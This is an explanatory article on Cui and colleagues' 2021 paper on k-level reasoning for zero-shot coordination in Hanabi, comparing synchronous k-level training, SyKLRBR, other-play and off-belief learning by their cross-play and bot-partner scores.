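# K-level reasoning for zero-shot coordination in Hanabi (Cui et al., 2021)

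## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* is a machine learning paper that Brandon Cui, Hengyuan Hu, Luis Pineda and Jakob Foerster presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Cui, Hu and Pineda worked at Facebook AI Research. Foerster is listed under the University of Oxford but did the work while at Facebook. The paper is about training AI agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, so that two agents from separate training runs can play well together the first time they meet. The method adapts k-level reasoning, a theory of how people think about one another in games, in which each player responds to an imagined partner who reasons one step less.

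### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's hand but not their own.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. The team shares eight hint tokens and three life tokens. A hint uses one hint token and names a colour or rank in the partner's hand, and the player giving it must point out every matching card. A played card counts if it is the next card in its stack's sequence; otherwise the team loses a life. Discarding a card or successfully playing a 5 returns one hint token. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25, but a team that loses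 all three lives scores zero.

Suppose one player points to a single card in their partner's hand and says it is green. The rules guarantee that this card is green and that the other four are not. This information is grounded, meaning it holds no matter who gave the hint or why. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) use this hint in *Off-Belief Learning* to show what a convention adds. If both players understand that they name a card's colour only when the card is playable, then "green" also means "playable", and the partner can play the card without knowing its rank. Identifying a card completely often takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank, so the convention saves a scarce hint token. If only one player holds the convention, the same hint can lose the team a life.

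Conventions also build on one another. Once each player expects the other to play a hinted card immediately, holding that card can signal that something else is more urgent.

Experienced human players rely heavily on such understandings. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used 425 games from a public website to calculate the exact chance that each played card would fail, given only what the rules guarantee. The plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than calculated. They attribute the difference to conventions, but acknowledge that a partner's simple tendency to hint at playable cards would produce some of it. The players also belong to a community that publishes and teaches a convention system, so the figure describes taught play rather than casual play.

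### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. Most research on cooperative agents has used self-play, in which a team trains and is tested together. If J(a, b) is the expected score when policy a takes one seat and policy b the other, self-play training searches for the pair that maximizes J(a, b). To measure cross-play, researchers use the same method to train two pairs, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), from different random starting points, then swap the partners. The cross-play score is the average of J(a₁, b₂) and J(a₂, b₁).

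*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) uses a one-round game to show how much the two scores can differ. Two agents each choose action A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
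| **Agent chooses B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent chooses C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, a team earns the most, 2, when both agents always choose A or both always choose B. The rules don't favour A over B, so which one a team learns depends on chance during training. When an agent from an A team meets one from a B team, they earn −2. If half the teams in a large population choose A and half choose B, randomly paired agents agree half the time and earn an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Agents that always chose C would earn 1 with any partner, but self-play training doesn't favour C because a team that has settled on A or B earns 2. Better optimisation would not help, because a method that found a self-play optimum every time would still average 0 with strangers.

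Hanabi allows many more such accidents. Its five colours are interchangeable, so any convention that ties a colour to a meaning would work equally well with the colours swapped. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the resulting drop in score with SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), then the strongest reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) method for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

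The twelve agents did not all have the same network, so their average cross-play score of 2.52 reflects differences in design as well as in seed. Leaving out the worst of them raised the average only to 3.02. A variant of SAD that also had to predict whether each card was playable or safe to discard had almost the same self-play score, 24.09, but a cross-play score of 17.65. Hu and colleagues (2020) attribute this higher cross-play score to agents acting more on grounded information. A self-play score close to the maximum is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will play with a stranger.

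### Two versions of the problem

Hu and colleagues (2020) defined zero-shot coordination as the problem of finding a training method whose separately trained agents cooperate well at their first meeting. In their setup, several designers each build an agent for games that nobody can specify in advance. The designers may agree on a learning rule but not on the strategies it produces, and the agents cannot practice together or see records of one another's play. They give the example of self-driving cars from different firms meeting in an unfamiliar traffic situation. The designers' task is easier because each agent only has to cope with partners built for the same purpose. The natural test is cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents with each other.

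Ad hoc teamplay drops that restriction, so the partner may come from a quite different method or be human. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), by Nolan Bard, Foerster and colleagues, proposed the game as a research benchmark with two tasks, one of which was ad hoc teamplay with a wide range of teammates the agent had never encountered. It recommended letting the agent first see ten games of those teammates playing among themselves.

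Cui and colleagues think the usual version of ad hoc teamplay has the wrong goal, because it rewards doing well with any strong self-play team, and in Hanabi those teams are often impossible for an outsider to follow. They also test with unfamiliar partners, but choose ones with which coordination is possible. The term "zero-shot coordination" has since come to be used more loosely. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies it to any new partner met without further training, and distinguishes cross-play within one algorithm from cross-play between different algorithms. Agents that score well in the first may not score well in the second, since agents trained by a single method can share habits that other agents lack.

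### How many steps people take

Designers who cannot share a convention can still share a way of reasoning about one another. One candidate is k-level reasoning, which comes from behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play games.

The standard illustration is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who expects everybody to reason that way guesses 22, and one more step gives 15. The guess after n steps is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where no player can gain by changing their guess while the others keep theirs.

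People stop after a few steps of reasoning. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds version with four groups of 15 to 18 people. The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were near 33 or 22, and no more than about a tenth reflected three or more steps. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, found a similar average of 36.56 among 72 people at the University of Virginia.

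A single guess is weak evidence of how someone reasoned, since a person may arrive at 33 for many reasons. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2006), the study that Cui and colleagues cite for k-level reasoning, Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore had 88 people each play 16 different two-person guessing games without feedback. Each style of reasoning produces a different sequence of guesses. For 43 people, the guesses matched one style exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify, so the theory describes about half the participants precisely and the rest more loosely.

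In k-level reasoning, a level k player gives the best response to level k−1 only. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that players instead respond to a mix of all the lower levels. Their model assumes that the share of people who do k steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution with average τ, f(k) = e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, and that each player knows the relative shares of the levels below. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted the data from many games. In a game where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average, a level 2 player with τ = 1.5 expects 40 per cent of the others to choose at random and 60 per cent to guess 33. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27, compared with 22 under k-level reasoning.

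All of this evidence comes from short games in which people try to outguess one another. Hanabi is long and cooperative, and much of its difficulty lies in reading signals, so the experiments are not direct evidence that people reason in levels when they play it. They do make it reasonable to guess that human partners reason only a limited number of steps.

### A random player as the common starting point

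Both theories need a level 0, a player who does not reason about others at all. In Hanabi, Cui and colleagues use one that picks uniformly at random among the legal moves. This player is an unrealistic partner, but it is useful for training because its hints carry no intention. When it names a card green, the only thing to learn is the card's colour, so a level 1 agent trained with it has only grounded information to use. The random player also treats all five colours alike, and any two designers can specify it without having met. If level 1 is the best response to that shared starting point, level 2 the best response to level 1, and so on, then separate runs should in principle produce the same policy at each level.

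In the three-action game, k-level reasoning works at level 1 but can fail at level 2. Against a random partner, A scores (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, B scores the same, and C scores 1. Every level 1 agent therefore chooses C, and agents from different runs are compatible without any agreement about A and B. At level 2, the expected partner always chooses C, so all three actions score 1. One run may then drift to A and another to B, and their agents will clash when paired. A cognitive hierarchy avoids this problem in this game. If a fraction w of the expected partners is still random and the rest choose C, A and B each average 1 − 2w/3, which is less than C's 1, so every level chooses C.

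Both theories fail at the first step in some games. Hu and colleagues (2020) describe a game with ten levers, in which two strangers get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. The tenth is the sensible choice because it is the only one that stands out. But a level 1 agent responds to a partner that pulls levers at random, so any of the nine earns it 0.1 on average and the tenth only 0.09. It therefore picks one of the nine, with no basis for choosing among them. Agents with a common starting point reach a common policy only if each best response is unique or the tied ones happen to be compatible.

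In Hanabi, a level 1 agent gains nothing by using a token to give its partner a hint, because the partner plays randomly and does not act on what it learns. Hu and colleagues (2021) regard this as a basic weakness of the approach, because an agent can learn to read hints literally at level 1 but can learn why anyone would give one only at higher levels.

Hu and colleagues (2020) tried both k-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies in Hanabi, hoping to reduce arbitrary choices and produce more human-like play, but neither method achieved high cross-play scores. Given the lever game, they called the failure unsurprising in hindsight. Cui and colleagues (2021) used the same hierarchy of levels, with a random policy at the lowest level, but trained all the levels at once instead of finishing each before starting the next.

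## How the levels are trained, and what this achieved

### Training a single level

Each level above the random player is a neural network trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The agent estimates how many more points each action will lead to, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates based on what happens next. The network has a memory, so its estimates can use everything the agent has seen in the current game. Each agent treats its partner as part of the environment, like the shuffled deck, so learning to score well means learning a best response to that partner.

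One machine trained each level. It ran 6,400 games at once and kept up to 131,072 past games in a buffer. Each gradient step adjusted the network's weights using a batch of 128 games from that buffer. The agent made some of its moves at random, as many as one in ten in some games and almost none in others, so that it kept trying actions it did not currently favour.

### One after another or all at once

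In sequential training, level 1 trains with the random player for 24 hours and then stops changing. Level 2 trains for 24 hours with the finished level 1, and so on, so a ladder of five levels takes five days. In synchronous training, all five levels start together from random weights, each on its own machine, and a central server holds a copy of every level. Each machine repeats the same steps for 24 hours:

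1. It fetches the latest copy of the level below from the server.
2. It runs games between its own agent and that copy, and takes 50 gradient steps.
3. It sends its agent's new weights to the server, where the level above can fetch them.

Training all the levels at once takes a day. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce computation, since five machines run for one day instead of one machine for five. Level 1 trains the same way under both schedules because its random partner never changes. When the levels train together, every higher level starts with a partner that can barely play and has to adapt as that partner improves.

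### What each level can learn

The random player soon loses all three lives, so a level 1 agent averages only 0.03 points with it. Two synchronously trained level 1 agents from different runs score 4.55 points together, because they can interpret hints but have not learned to give useful ones.

Level 2 is the first level whose partner acts on the information it receives, so level 2 can learn to give useful hints. It averages 9.95 points with level 1, while two level 2 agents from different runs average 15.67 because both give hints. Level 3 is the first level whose partner gives hints for a reason, so it can benefit from inferring that reason. For example, if level 2 mostly points out cards that will soon be playable, level 3 can risk playing a hinted card before it knows both colour and rank. The average cross-play score between agents of the same level rises to 20.67 at level 3, 21.05 at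 level 4 and 22.14 at level 5.

### A best response to the whole ladder

The paper's final method, SyKLRBR (synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response), trains one more agent alongside the five levels, and this agent is the one meant to play with strangers. It trains with partners from every level, in shares that follow a Poisson distribution, so a level d steps below the top has a share of e⁻¹/d!. About 37% of its games are with level 5, 37% with level 4, 18% with level 3, 6% with level 2, and the rest with level 1 and the random player. Cui and colleagues suggest that such an agent can adapt to its partner during a game, but they did not test this.

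Cui et al. also trained a synchronous cognitive hierarchy. They report that level 5's partners were about 37% level 1, 37% level 2, 20% level 3 and 6% level 4. The formula they state, a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, would instead give 33%, 33%, 22% and 11%. Either way, at least two thirds of the partners come from levels 1 and 2.

Unlike the model of Camerer and colleagues, this mix leaves out the random player from level 2 upwards. Level 2 therefore responds only to level 1, as in k-level reasoning. Leaving out the random player also removes the protection against ties that having some random partners provided in the three-action game.

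### The test partners

For each method, Cui and colleagues trained five agents from different seeds and measured cross-play among them. They then paired the agents with three bots that none of them had trained with.

Rank Bot is trained with other-play, a method that shuffles the colours one player sees in each training game so that the pair cannot attach a meaning to any one colour. Rank Bot tells its partner to play a card by naming the card's rank. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot names the 3, and a partner that shares the convention plays it without knowing its colour.

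Color Bot would name the red card instead. Agents rarely learn this habit on their own, so Cui and colleagues gave Color Bot a bonus of 0.25 for every colour hint until its training levelled off, then removed the bonus and trained it for another 24 hours. They also blanked out the part of its input that records the last move, which made results more consistent between runs.

Clone Bot is a human proxy, an agent that stands in for human partners. It was trained on records of 208,974 games that people played on the website Board Game Arena. Each game provided two training examples, one for each player, and the network learned to predict that player's moves. Hu and colleagues (2021) built a Clone Bot in much the same way from 240,954 games on the same site, and it averaged 21.01 points when playing with itself. This score gives a rough idea of what a partner who knew its habits could achieve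 with it.

### The scores

The table gives average scores for the top level of each ladder and for the extra agent of SyKLRBR.

| Method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential k-level | 17.17 ± 0.98 | 14.80 ± 1.77 | 12.36 ± 1.44 | 13.03 ± 1.91 |
| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy | 21.42 ± 0.10 | 14.13 ± 0.16 | 15.12 ± 0.27 | 14.59 ± 0.25 |
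| Synchronous k-level | 22.14 ± 0.12 | 17.21 ± 0.86 | 15.90 ± 0.30 | 15.86 ± 0.23 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.29 ± 0.05 | 17.62 ± 0.69 | 17.01 ± 0.45 | 16.59 ± 0.16 |

Synchronous training adds about five points in cross-play. Its 2.83-point advantage with Clone Bot is less certain, because the sequential runs varied so much that their average has a margin of error of 1.91. The greater consistency of synchronous training is also useful, since a designer who trains only one agent cannot count on a good run. Hu and colleagues (2021) reverse the two sequential scores for Rank Bot and Color Bot, so the scores are probably swapped in one of the papers. Synchronous training scores higher with both bots under either labelling.

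The error margins on the cross-play scores are probably too narrow. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual calculation, which they attribute to Cui and colleagues among others, treats the pairings of agents as independent. But five agents make 20 ordered pairings, and each agent appears in eight of them. All three ladders train level 1 in the same way, yet its cross-play scores were 3.82 ± 0.19, 4.33 ± 0.12 and 4.55 ± 0.11, which differ by more than those margins suggest. This extra variation is far too small to explain a gap of five points, but gaps of less than a point deserve some caution.

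Synchronous training accounts for only part of the improvement on earlier work. Hu and colleagues (2020) trained ten levels in sequence. The best of them scored 6.87 in cross-play, and from level 4 onwards the even-numbered levels scored only about 2. Their level 5 scored 6.14, while Cui and colleagues' level 5 scored 17.17 when it was also trained sequentially. Cui and colleagues used a different network, and they attribute some of the improvement to modern engineering practice.

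The cognitive hierarchy did worse than the k-level ladder on every measure. Cui and colleagues attribute this to its weak partners, most of which come from the lowest levels. An agent has less reason to give or trust hints when its partner may be a poor player. Cui and colleagues compare the hierarchy's result to level 3 of the k-level ladder, though the hierarchy's cross-play score is slightly above that of level 4.

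The reason SyKLRBR does better than level 5 is less clear. Cui and colleagues credit the mix of partners. But the extra agent comes after five levels and plays mostly with the highest two, so it is something like a sixth level, and they report no ordinary level 6 for comparison. Cross-play scores rose by 1.09 points from level 4 to level 5, and by 1.15 from level 5 to the extra agent. Scores with all three bots were also still rising at level 5, so an ordinary level 6 might have brought some of the same gain.

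Cui and colleagues described 16.59 as the best result yet with Clone Bot, ahead of 16.00 for off-belief learning. But Hu and colleagues (2021), who developed off-belief learning, reported a higher score of 16.76 for it.

### Overfitting to one partner

Sequential agents score about the same in cross-play (17.17) as with copies of themselves (16.97). These similar scores don't show that the agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because a k-level agent never trains with a copy of itself. It trains with the level below, so the more informative test is to compare its score with that level from its own run to its score with the same level from other runs.

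| Level | Sequential, own run | Sequential, other runs | Synchronous, own run | Synchronous, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 9.95 | 9.81 |
| 3 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 19.27 | 18.85 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 22.61 | 22.45 |
| 5 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 23.47 | 23.16 |

The sequential level 5 loses almost six points when paired with a level 4 from another run, while the synchronous level 5 loses 0.31 points. The sequential agents have overfitted, meaning they learned one partner's quirks along with the general skill of playing with partners of that kind.

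The gap first appears at level 3. Level 2 trains with a partner whose hints have no purpose, so it has little to misread. Level 3's partner hints deliberately and has its own habits, which stay the same in every game because the partner is frozen. Level 3 can come to rely on those habits, and level 4 then trains with a partner that relies on them.

Many of the lost points come from games in which the team runs out of lives. The sequential level 5 loses 0.4% of games this way when paired with its own level 4, and 19.8% when paired with level 4 agents from other runs. For synchronous agents, the rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.6%. The margin on the 19.8% is ±18.0, so a few very bad pairings may account for most of these losses. If the lost games would otherwise have earned an average score, they account for about 4.4 of the 5.7 points lost.

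Cui and colleagues also looked at how the agents valued each possible move when they lost their last life. In more than 90% of cases, the agent gave a positive value to playing a card, which lost the game, and negative values to discarding and hinting, which were safe. Estimates this wrong suggest that the agent had reached a situation unlike those it trained on.

### Why a changing partner might help

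Cui and colleagues explain the benefit of synchronous training through entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are. A policy that chooses action i with probability pᵢ has entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. An untrained network gives every action nearly the same value, so the researchers expect its choices to be close to random. As training goes on, the values move apart and the choices become less random. The finished policy is therefore the least random version, and in sequential training it is the only version that the next level is trained with.

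In synchronous training, the next level trains with every version of its partner, and the mix of these versions is more random than the individual versions are. For example, if an early version always names the red cards in some situation and a later one always names the blue, each has an entropy of zero, but an even mix of the two has an entropy of log 2. In general, the entropy of an average policy is never lower than the average of the separate policies' entropies.

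A more random partner leads the agent into a wider range of situations, which prepares it better for an unfamiliar partner, but it also makes the partner's actions less informative. For example, if a card has a 30% chance of being playable and a fully trained partner names its colour if and only if it is playable, the hint makes the agent certain that it can play the card. But if half the agent's games are with an earlier version of the partner that names the colour half the time regardless, the agent receives the hint in 75% of cases when the card is playable and 25% when it isn't. The hint then raises the chance that the card is playable only to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.175), or about 56%. That is too risky to act on alone, so the agent does better to wait for grounded information.

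This account assumes that an untrained network chooses almost at random, which is true only if it picks each action with probability proportional to a smooth function of the action's value. The agents here mostly take the highest-valued action, so an untrained one may be arbitrary without being random. The rest of the argument still holds, because a succession of different arbitrary policies averages out to a random one.

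To test whether a changing partner's actions reveal less about the cards, Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden cards from level 1's play. One network was trained on the play of the finished level 1 agent, and another on the play of ten snapshots taken during its training. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the right answer. Over three seeds, it was 1.58 ± 0.01 for the finished agent and 1.70 ± 0.01 for the snapshots, so the changing partner's actions did reveal less.

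This measurement supports one link in the argument, and only for level 1. Level 2 trains with level 1 as its partner, and at level 2 sequential training produced no gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. The damage starts at level 3, which trains with level 2, but there is no such measurement of level 2's play. Cui and colleagues also did not train a sequential level with saved snapshots of the level below, which would have shown whether a varied partner is enough to prevent overfitting.

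An experiment by Hu and colleagues (2020) suggests that training with changing partners is not enough to remove arbitrary conventions. They trained two separate groups of four agents, whose members learned together in random pairings, without a hierarchy of levels. Agents from different groups scored about 20 together, against 23.5 within a group. The two groups used colour hints in quite different ways, but they seldom gave such hints, which is the main reason the score between groups did not fall further.

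### Ties and remaining weaknesses

Cui and colleagues do not prove any theorem about their method, and it does not rule out ties between best responses, which could lead separate runs to different policies. Forkel and colleagues later proved that, in an idealised setting, separate runs reach the same policy if entropy regularization is strong enough, but their result does not cover k-level training.

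Two hints in Hanabi could tie when a card needs both a colour hint and a rank hint, because a level 1 partner that takes hints literally will often end up equally well informed whichever comes first. One run's level 2 agent might usually start with colour and another's with rank, and their level 3 agents could then interpret the same hint differently. The high cross-play scores indicate that synchronous training keeps such differences small in this game, though they don't explain why.

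Training in levels may not make agents from different runs compatible in other games. Hu and colleagues (2021) tried a cognitive hierarchy on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can signal with a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to let the partner see the animal, or leave with 1 point. Level 1 agents left. At higher levels, some runs used the lamp to mean "cat" and others to mean "dog", so agents from different runs either gained 10 points or lost 10 when paired.

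Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can still be brittle with unfamiliar bots. SyKLRBR scores about six points less with Color Bot and Rank Bot than in cross-play, and almost seven less with Clone Bot. They also point to a mismatch between the partner a level learns from and the partner it has to play with. Level 4, for example, learns by playing with level 3 but serves as the training partner for level 5, whose play may lead to situations level 4 has never trained for. Level 5 is then learning from a partner that may be playing badly. They don't establish how often this happens or how to correct it.

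## Other ways to prevent incompatible conventions

Training in levels relies on a shared starting point and does not guarantee that separate runs will agree. Researchers have also tried to remove arbitrary conventions by changing the score an agent trains to maximize, its assumptions about its partner's past moves, or how randomly it plays.

### Other-play

Other-play, the method behind Rank Bot, comes from Hu and colleagues (2020). It starts from a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and scores unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J(a, b), while other-play searches for the pair with the highest average

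E_φ[J(a, φ(b))],

where φ is a symmetry picked at random and φ(b) is policy b with its labels changed to match. If b hints red to mean "play your second card", φ(b) might hint blue or white to mean the same thing. Its partner cannot know which colour to expect, so the convention stops earning points and training has no reason to keep it. In practice, each player gets its own random recolouring in every training game, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

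Other-play solves the lever game, where k-level reasoning fails. Under other-play, an agent that always pulls one particular lever worth 1 is paired with a relabelled partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine levers worth 1, so it averages about 0.11. Pulling the lever worth 0.9 earns 0.9 every time, because no symmetry moves that lever. Hu and colleagues (2020) also proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of learning rules scores higher. The proof assumes that designers have no labels to agree on.

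This result is useful only if both designers reach compatible optima. Forkel and colleagues, citing work by Treutlein and others from 2021, point out that other-play can have several incompatible optima. In one small game, two players earn 1 point if both choose A or both choose B, half a point if one chooses A and the other C, and nothing otherwise. The half point makes A and B different, so the game has no symmetries and other-play reduces to self-play. One run can settle on A and another on B, and agents from these two runs earn nothing when paired.

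The same thing happens in Hanabi because colours and ranks are not interchangeable. Shuffling the colours rules out "red means discard", but it allows both "a rank hint means play" and "a colour hint means play". Other-play agents usually learn the rank convention, but one of the twelve original runs produced an agent that learned the colour convention and was the worst partner for the others. In later tests by Hu and colleagues (2021), other-play agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play but only 4.05 with Color Bot.

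Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard in general. Forkel and colleagues mention a method that learns them from the game, but it finds only approximate symmetries and may miss some.

### Off-belief learning

In self-play, each agent can adapt to chance patterns in the other's play until the two share a private code. Off-belief learning prevents this by training the agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, while expecting both players to use the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on.

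Let h be everything the agent has observed and s a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of the agent's position is then

V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h, π₀) · V^π₁(s).

The first factor is the probability of each history if π₀ had made all the moves so far. The second is the expected score from that point if both players follow π₁. The agent values each action in the same way and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and T is a temperature that controls how random the choices are.

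Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that, for any π₀ and any T above zero, this procedure has exactly one solution. Their proof works backwards from the last turn. On that turn, π₀ alone determines what the agent believes about the hidden cards, so each action has a fixed value and the formula gives one set of probabilities. Those probabilities fix the action values on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Tied actions get equal probabilities, so separate runs can't break ties differently.

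The uniqueness theorem for off-belief learning requires a game of limited length in which players take turns. If two players choose between two options at the same time and score only by matching, neither has a past move to interpret, and off-belief learning can settle on either option, as self-play can. Making the players move in turn, with the first move hidden from the second player, restores uniqueness, but the policy may depend on who goes first.

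When π₀ plays at random, its hints reveal only grounded information, as in level 1 of k-level training. But an off-belief agent is also trained to expect a competent partner in future turns, so it learns to give useful hints. Off-belief agents from separate runs average 20.85 points at level 1, compared with 4.55 for synchronous k-level training. The off-belief agent knows both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays, and many of the others are safe to play anyway.

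Repeating the procedure with level 1 as the new π₀ gives level 2, and so on. This brings conventions back, but their origin can be traced. For example, level 1 hints colour or rank first depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a playable card, so level 2 can infer something from that choice. By level 4, the cross-play score is 23.76.

This method requires a more demanding training procedure. A network first learns to predict the player's hidden hand from games played by π₀. At each move in training, the program draws an imagined hand from these predictions, continues the game from there through the partner's reply, and uses the result to update the agent. This requires a simulator that can start from any imagined position. K-level training only needs ordinary games, an advantage that Cui and colleagues emphasize. This advantage matters little in a card game but could matter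 a great deal in settings that can't be reset at will.

### The cat-and-dog game by hand

The cat-and-dog game shows the difference between the methods. Alice sees the animal and can signal to Bob with a lamp for free, give up 5 points to reveal the animal to him, or leave for 1 point. If she stays, Bob can guess the animal, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or leave for 0.5 points.

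In off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice acted at random. The lamp then carries no information, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he leaves for 0.5. If she has shown him the animal, he names it and gets 10. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so using the lamp is worth 0.5 to her, leaving is worth 1 and revealing the animal is worth −5 + 10 = 5. She therefore reveals it. Hu and colleagues (2021) found that agents from separate runs earned 5 together.

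They do not apply k-level reasoning to this game, but the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The table gives the value of each of Alice's actions when Bob picks randomly among "cat", "dog" and leaving, and when he is the level 1 Bob, who has trained with a random Alice.

| Alice's action | With random Bob | With level 1 Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Set the lamp** | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| **Reveal the animal** | −4.83 | 5 |
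| **Leave** | 1 | 1 |

Level 1 Alice therefore leaves and level 2 Alice reveals. But level 2 Bob trains with level 1 Alice, who always leaves, so he never gets a turn and doesn't learn how to respond to the lamp or even to an animal he can see. Level 3 Alice then responds to whatever this untrained Bob happens to do. If he answers "cat" when the lamp is on and "dog" when it is off, she can earn 10 by using the lamp that way, but another run may produce the opposite code.

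This fits the incompatible lamp codes that Hu and colleagues found at the higher levels of their cognitive hierarchies. A true cognitive hierarchy, with some random players in every mix, should do better. Level 2 Bob would still meet random Alices, so he would learn to name an animal he sees. A hand calculation shows that level 2 Alice reveals as long as fewer than about 41% of her partners are random. With the average of 1.5 reasoning steps that Camerer and colleagues found, the share is 40%, so revealing is worth 1.07, barely better than leaving. The reported runs may have been closer to k-level reasoning, since Hu and colleagues (2021) describe their k-level method for Hanabi as a variant of cognitive hierarchies similar to the one used in this game.

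A little randomness would also fix the k-level hierarchy. If level 1 Alice occasionally revealed the animal or set the lamp at random, level 2 Bob would learn to name the animal when he sees it and to leave when he sees only the lamp. Level 3 Alice would then learn to reveal the animal.

### Comparing the scores

The table compares the three methods in two-player Hanabi, using the scores available to Cui and colleagues for off-belief learning.

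| Method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 ± 0.68 | 4.05 ± 0.37 | 22.81 ± 0.87 | 8.55 ± 0.48 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 ± 0.03 | 13.21 ± 0.34 | 10.83 ± 0.26 | 13.80 ± 0.19 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 ± 0.06 | 21.78 ± 0.42 | 14.46 ± 0.59 | 16.00 ± 0.13 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.29 ± 0.05 | 17.62 ± 0.69 | 17.01 ± 0.45 | 16.59 ± 0.16 |

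Other-play's score of 8.55 with Clone Bot, which imitates human play, is a better test of its flexibility than its high score with Rank Bot, because Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents. Even level 1 of off-belief learning, which has no conventions, scores five points higher with Clone Bot.

Off-belief learning scores four points higher than SyKLRBR with Color Bot and two and a half points lower with Rank Bot. Off-belief learning's score with Color Bot rises at every level, but its score with Rank Bot peaks at level 2 and then falls by a point and a half, so its higher levels seem to have moved towards colour conventions. SyKLRBR's scores with the three bots are almost equal.

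Whether SyKLRBR set a record with Clone Bot depends on which version of the off-belief learning paper is used for comparison. Cui and colleagues quote a score of 16.00 for off-belief learning from an earlier version, whose Clone Bot learned from the same number of games as theirs and scored 19.38 with itself. The August 2021 version used a new Clone Bot, trained on more games, and reported 16.76 for off-belief learning. The other methods' scores with Clone Bot did not change, most likely because Hu and colleagues retested only their own agents with the new bot. If so, SyKLRBR's 16.59 and off-belief learning's 16.76 come from games with different partners, and the gap of 0.17 doesn't show which method is better.

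The swapped Rank Bot and Color Bot scores for sequential k-level training have a different cause, because both versions of the off-belief paper give the same scores. The off-belief paper and Cui and colleagues both list 14.80 and then 12.36, but the off-belief paper puts the Rank Bot column first, while Cui and colleagues start with Color Bot. Somebody probably copied the pair without changing the order. The off-belief scores match in both papers, so the swap doesn't affect the comparison with SyKLRBR.

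Differences in implementation also make small gaps in cross-play scores hard to interpret. Forkel and colleagues reimplemented off-belief learning with a different learning algorithm, and its sixth level scored 24.30. In three-player Hanabi, their level 4 scored 24.47, while the original level 4 scored 23.02. This 1.45-point improvement from reimplementing the same method is three times the gap between off-belief learning and SyKLRBR in the table.

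Off-team learning, which Cui, Hu and others published in 2022, extends off-belief learning. Forkel and colleagues report that it also reached 24.30 in two-player cross-play. That was the best published score until they beat it with a much simpler method.

### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues trained agents through ordinary self-play with independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The network gives each action a probability, and training raises the probabilities of actions that turn out better than expected. Such methods commonly add a bonus for entropy, weighted by a coefficient α, to keep the agent from settling on one action too early. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger than usual. After training, they had the agent always take its most probable action.

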